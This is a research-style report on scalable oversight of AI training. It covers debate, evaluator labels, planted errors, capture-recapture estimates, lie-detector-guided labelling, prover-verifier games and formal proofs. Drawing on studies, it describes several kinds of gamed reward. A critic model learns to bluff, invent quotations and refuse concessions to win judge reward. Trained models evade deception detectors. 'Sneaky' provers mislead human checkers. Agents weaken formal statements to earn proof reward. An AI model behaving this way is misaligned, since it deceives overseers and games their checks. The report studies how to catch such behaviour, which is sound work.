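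In most runs, Bob's instructions were to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did. Later it almost never conceded and behaved much like a Bob instructed to argue against Alice, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. As a result, the judge rarely received a concession, which could have been good evidence that an answer was right. Many of Bob's late critiques pointed to steps that Alice had skipped, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem.

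Another experiment concerned flaws that an opponent can find but not explain. Bob learned to say whether a solution was right reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it directly for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect the judge was too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too attached to its first impression.

The statistics behind these results treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the comparison of peak accuracies look more certain than it is. The results also come from mathematics, where problems have definite answers. In a field without them, the judge would find it harder to tell a valid objection from one that only seems valid.

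It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, an unchanging critic did no better than no critic, so they consider joint training essential. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work in similar settings that suggests it is not. If an unchanging critic is enough, much of the case for debate over ordinary critiques disappears.

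### As the gap grows

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied on bluffing, inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge. However, Alice's replies also came to include capital letters and accusations. Replies had made no difference with the normal judge, so extra rounds may be worthwhile mainly when the judge is weak.

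Engels and colleagues' estimates for chains of overseers suggest that this has limits. Debate gave the best results of their four games, but even in debate the overseer's chance of success at a gap of 400 Elo points was only about half, and it fell as the opponent became stronger. For comparison, doubling the gap in chess from 400 to 800 Elo points cuts the weaker player's expected score from about 9% to about 1%.

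A small gap in ability between the judge and the debaters isn't ideal either. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern in their model judges, although human judges, presumably the furthest behind the debaters, improved. The gap can also change during a single training run. In the 2026 experiment, Alice began slightly worse at solving the problems than the judge and soon overtook it, since the judge did not change.

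## Feedback designs that record what was checked

Critics and debaters give evaluators more chances to notice an error, but the training data still contains only a verdict. An evaluator who raises no objection to a claim may have confirmed it, failed to understand it or never read it. Developers can ask evaluators to record which of these happened, and can measure how many errors evaluators miss even when they check.

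### Three reasons for having no objection

In an invented example, a model's reports contain 1,000 factual claims, 800 right and 200 wrong. A reviewer has time to check 600 claims, picked at random, and can answer "could not tell" for any of them.

| Label | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked and found correct | 420 | 20 | 95% |
| Checked and could not tell | 50 | 40 | 56% |
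| Not checked | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Checked and found wrong | 10 | 60 | 14% |

If the form records only objections, the top three rows merge into one group of 930 claims with no objection, 85% of them right. The learner then rates the confirmed claims as less reliable than they are and the undecided ones as more reliable. It also treats 140 wrong claims as approved, although only 20 of them passed a check.

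Merging the labels also affects what the model learns to write. The reviewer rejected 14% of the claims they could decide (70 of 510) and none of the claims they couldn't decide. If a reward model can recognise hard claims, for example because they cite obscure legal doctrines, it will learn that these are never rejected. It will then score them above claims anyone can look up, and the policy will write more hard claims.

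With separate labels, the developer can train the reward model on the claims that the reviewer found correct or wrong, and leave the unread ones out of the loss. If reviewers choose what to read, the developer also needs something like the propensity correction for copied answers. "Could not tell" shouldn't count for or against a claim, but the developer can send those claims to an expert, or train a second model to predict which claims reviewers can't judge and withhold reward for them. Christiano and colleagues did neither with the pairs of clips that evaluators called impossible to compare.

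Treating "could not tell" as "wrong" would penalise 50 right claims along with 40 wrong ones. A developer might accept this to get reports that people can check, but the model would also learn to leave out true claims that are hard to verify.

The labels depend on evaluators using them honestly. An evaluator paid per verdict has a reason to guess, and can mark a claim as checked after a glance. Even the honest reviewer in the example passed 20 wrong claims, a number the label alone can't show.

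### Planting known errors

A developer can estimate how many errors evaluators miss by planting a known error in each of a few outputs, mixing these with ordinary work and counting how many the evaluators accept. If evaluators accept 12 of 40 planted errors, their estimated false positive rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. CriticGPT's contractors inserted bugs in a similar way, but to train a critic.

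The developer can then use this rate to estimate how many real errors the evaluators missed. If the same evaluators catch 70% of errors and found 28 real ones, there were probably about 28 / 0.7 = 40 in total, so they missed about 12. Planting errors could also correct a learner that trusts silence too much because it underestimates how many errors its reviewer misses.

Planting errors to estimate how many real ones evaluators miss works only if the two kinds are about as hard to notice. Suppose evaluators catch 70% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones. If they find 28 real errors, the developer will estimate that they missed 12, when they actually missed 42. People can plant only errors they can think of, and training may already have removed most of those. The developer therefore needs to keep replacing the planted errors, preferably with mistakes that earlier evaluators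 missed and somebody discovered later.

Telling evaluators about the test may make them more careful, but this does no harm if they can't tell which outputs are part of it. The developer must also keep the altered outputs out of the training data or label them as wrong, because evaluators will have approved some of them.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Comparing the errors found by two independent reviewers gives an estimate of how many both missed, without planting any. Biologists count animals the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 for inspections, in which people read code or design documents to find defects, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture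 Models with Two Inspectors*, cite a literature review in which inspections found only 57% of defects on average.

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a report, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 10 | 10 |
| Missed by A | 5 | Unknown |

B found half of the errors that A found. If B is equally good at finding the errors that A missed, B's 15 errors are half of the total, which must be 30. In general, the estimate is

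$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers each reviewer found and *n*_AB is the number both found. Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unseen.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find, but real errors vary in difficulty. Suppose a report has 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and 16.4 of them are the same. The formula gives a total of about 24.4. Since the reviewers have found 23.6 different errors between them, this implies that less than one remains. In fact, 16.4 remain, nearly all of them hard.

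The estimate is too low because the reviewers' lists overlap for the wrong reason. They agree so often because both found the easy errors, but the formula takes the agreement as a sign that they found nearly everything. If *p*_A and *p*_B are the reviewers' chances of finding a particular error, and a bar means the average over all *N* errors, the estimate comes out at roughly

$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{\bar p_A\,\bar p_B}{\bar p_A\,\bar p_B + \operatorname{cov}(p_A, p_B)}$$

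The covariance is positive when errors that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. Here it is 0.16 and both averages are 0.5, so the estimate is 61% of the true number. If the reviewers have different specialities, the covariance can be negative and the estimate too high. There may also be errors that neither reviewer could ever find. Adding 20 of those to the report with 30 errors would not change the table, so the estimate would still be 30.

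El-Emam and Laitenberger compared six versions of the method in simulations of 48 situations, varying the inspectors' skill and the number and difficulty of hard defects. The best was a version by Chapman that corrects for small numbers and allows for inspectors of different ability. It led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports in its abstract that with fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Both findings can be true because a rough estimate can be good enough for deciding whether to reinspect.

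The bias can go in either direction. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* used requirements documents from a student project, with naturally occurring defects. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

For training data, a two-reviewer estimate is safest used as a warning. A high estimate of remaining errors means the labels need more work, but a low one doesn't show that they are clean, especially when both reviewers are AI models, because models share many mistakes. Pairing a model with a person, or two people with different training, should make the estimate more informative. The reviewers need to work without seeing each other's comments, because copied findings also increase the overlap.

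### Using a lie detector to decide who checks

Few developers can afford an expert check on every output. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduces Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), which uses a model's internal activity to decide which answers get an expert check. A small classifier reads this activity from a layer halfway through the network at the end of an answer and estimates whether the answer is deceptive. Answers that score above a threshold go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who can be fooled. The resulting preferences train a reward model in the usual way.

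Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tested SOLiD on larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Their dataset pairs truthful and deceptive answers to the same question. In one example, an assistant helping an activist plan a protest against a company has a report that the company has obtained her personal data. When she asks how the plans are going, the truthful answer mentions the leak, while the deceptive one praises the plans and leaves it out.

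Fixed rewards replaced both labellers. A lie that the detector missed scored 2, the truth scored 1 and a flagged lie scored −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector missed the lie and 12% of the time when the detector flagged it.

When the detector flagged 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of those from the version with 405 billion. This decline with size is encouraging, and a second family of models showed the same trend when the detector caught most lies. However, the larger models had lied less before reinforcement learning began, which may partly explain the decline. Their reward models favoured undetected lies no less than the smaller models' did, and favoured them more when the detectors were weaker.

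Even 14% is far more than the 1% of lies that the detector missed in the training data. The final test used a different detection threshold, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a good detector doesn't guarantee an honest model. In the original paper, SOLiD could produce honest models or models that evaded the detector. Honesty was more likely with a more accurate detector, less exploration during training and a stronger KL penalty tying the policy to an honest starting model.

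A variant, SOLiD-Defer, drops the expensive labeller and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if it is true. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish answers found to be false from those that only looked suspicious. When the detector flagged at least 90% of lies, this variant led to roughly 10–20% undetected deception, similar to the full method. That measure counts only lies, so it wouldn't show whether the trained model had also become less willing to give honest answers that look suspicious.

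False alarms become a serious problem when the detector's training data differs from the data it has to judge. With the detector set to catch 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues found these rates:

| Detector's training data | Honest Llama answers flagged | Honest Qwen answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the task | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other datasets | 3.7–14% | 43–67% |

At the worst of these rates, the expensive labeller would have to check about two thirds of the honest answers, which removes most of the saving. The researchers advise developers to spend money on varied, representative training data for the detector, and to train the detector on the model's own answers if the model will later learn from those answers.

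The experiments leave out much of the difficulty of real labelling. No people labelled the answers. Every comparison paired one truthful answer with one lie, and the lie was always apparent from the conversation, so a monitor that read the text could have caught it. Research summarised by the UK AI Security Institute also found that detectors based on internal activity did much worse on models trained to deceive than on models prompted to lie.

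A lie detector also helps with only some missed errors. It may detect from a model's internal activity that the model noticed the amendment to the lease but left it out. If the model overlooked the amendment, there is no lie to detect, and the answer with the wrong notice period goes to the labeller who is easier to fool.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Another way to reduce missed errors is to make outputs easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with primary-school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the answers right, it became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to assess. The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, together with a smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

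1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the provers' solutions from earlier rounds and the known answers.
2. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned the most for a correct solution that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover for an incorrect one that did.
3. The verifier trained again on a mixture that included the new solutions.

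The sneaky prover in effect plants errors automatically, and it adapts as the verifier improves, so evaluators don't face a fixed set of errors that everyone has learned to spot. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems.

People who checked the solutions under a time limit became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions, although that prover had trained only against a small model. They became less accurate on the sneaky prover's. The same procedure therefore produces both clearer explanations and a model that is better at misleading people, so developers need to be sure which role a deployed model has learned.

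The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check but less accurate than those of the model trained only on correctness, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a legibility tax. The method also needs known answers to calculate both players' rewards, which limits its use on questions that nobody can yet judge reliably.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed during training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. Solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work. The translator also has to be faithful, because if it silently repaired or disguised a faulty step, the reader would be checking a different argument from the solver's.

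### Proofs that a program can check

A program can check some outputs. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a simple program, the proof checker, can confirm each one. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs a good task for language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it sounds. Catching an invalid argument then doesn't depend on the reader's attention, expertise or trust in the model.

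In October 2026, Anthropic and the startup Theorem applied formal verification to existing software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for crashes. A passing fuzz test shows only that none of the inputs it tried caused a crash, while the proofs cover every input up to a size limit.

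EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to compiled programs that run a single thread on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The core of Rocq, a long-established proof system, checked the proofs. Anthropic is also publishing the statements that Claude could not prove, so users can distinguish a program with a proof from one for which Claude tried and failed to find one. The label "could not tell" serves a similar purpose for a human reviewer.

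A lease calculator that ignored amendments would never crash, but it would get amended leases wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Proving that a program had no logic bugs would require writing those rules down, and people would have to judge whether the written rules were right.

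*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45), and asked it to write the claim in formal language. The model specified that *x* was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A checker would accept the proof because every step is valid.

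Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, also cite a study of an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics. The checker's software accepted 89.5% of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statements it has to prove. In RLHF terms, the checker makes the training reward very reliable for the stated theorem, but a gap remains between proving that theorem and earning the true reward.

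Formal proof can still reduce the amount that people have to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs by Google DeepMind's agents about the security of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on about 26,000 lines of definitions, statements and rules for how the processor works. People guided the agent that wrote the statements, and other agents then had to prove exactly what had been approved. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the 26,000 lines, which are about 0.4% of the length of the proofs. But that is still a lot of technical text, and reviewers can miss errors in it for the usual reasons. Planting errors in the definitions, or comparing two independent reviews of them, would help measure how many they miss.

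Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have verified and what the proof assumes. Keles also doubts that user-facing parts of software, such as interfaces, have a single definition of correctness to verify against. Much of the advice people ask chatbots for has the same problem. A proof could establish that "two months" follows from the clauses someone entered, but a person would still have to notice that the amendment was missing.
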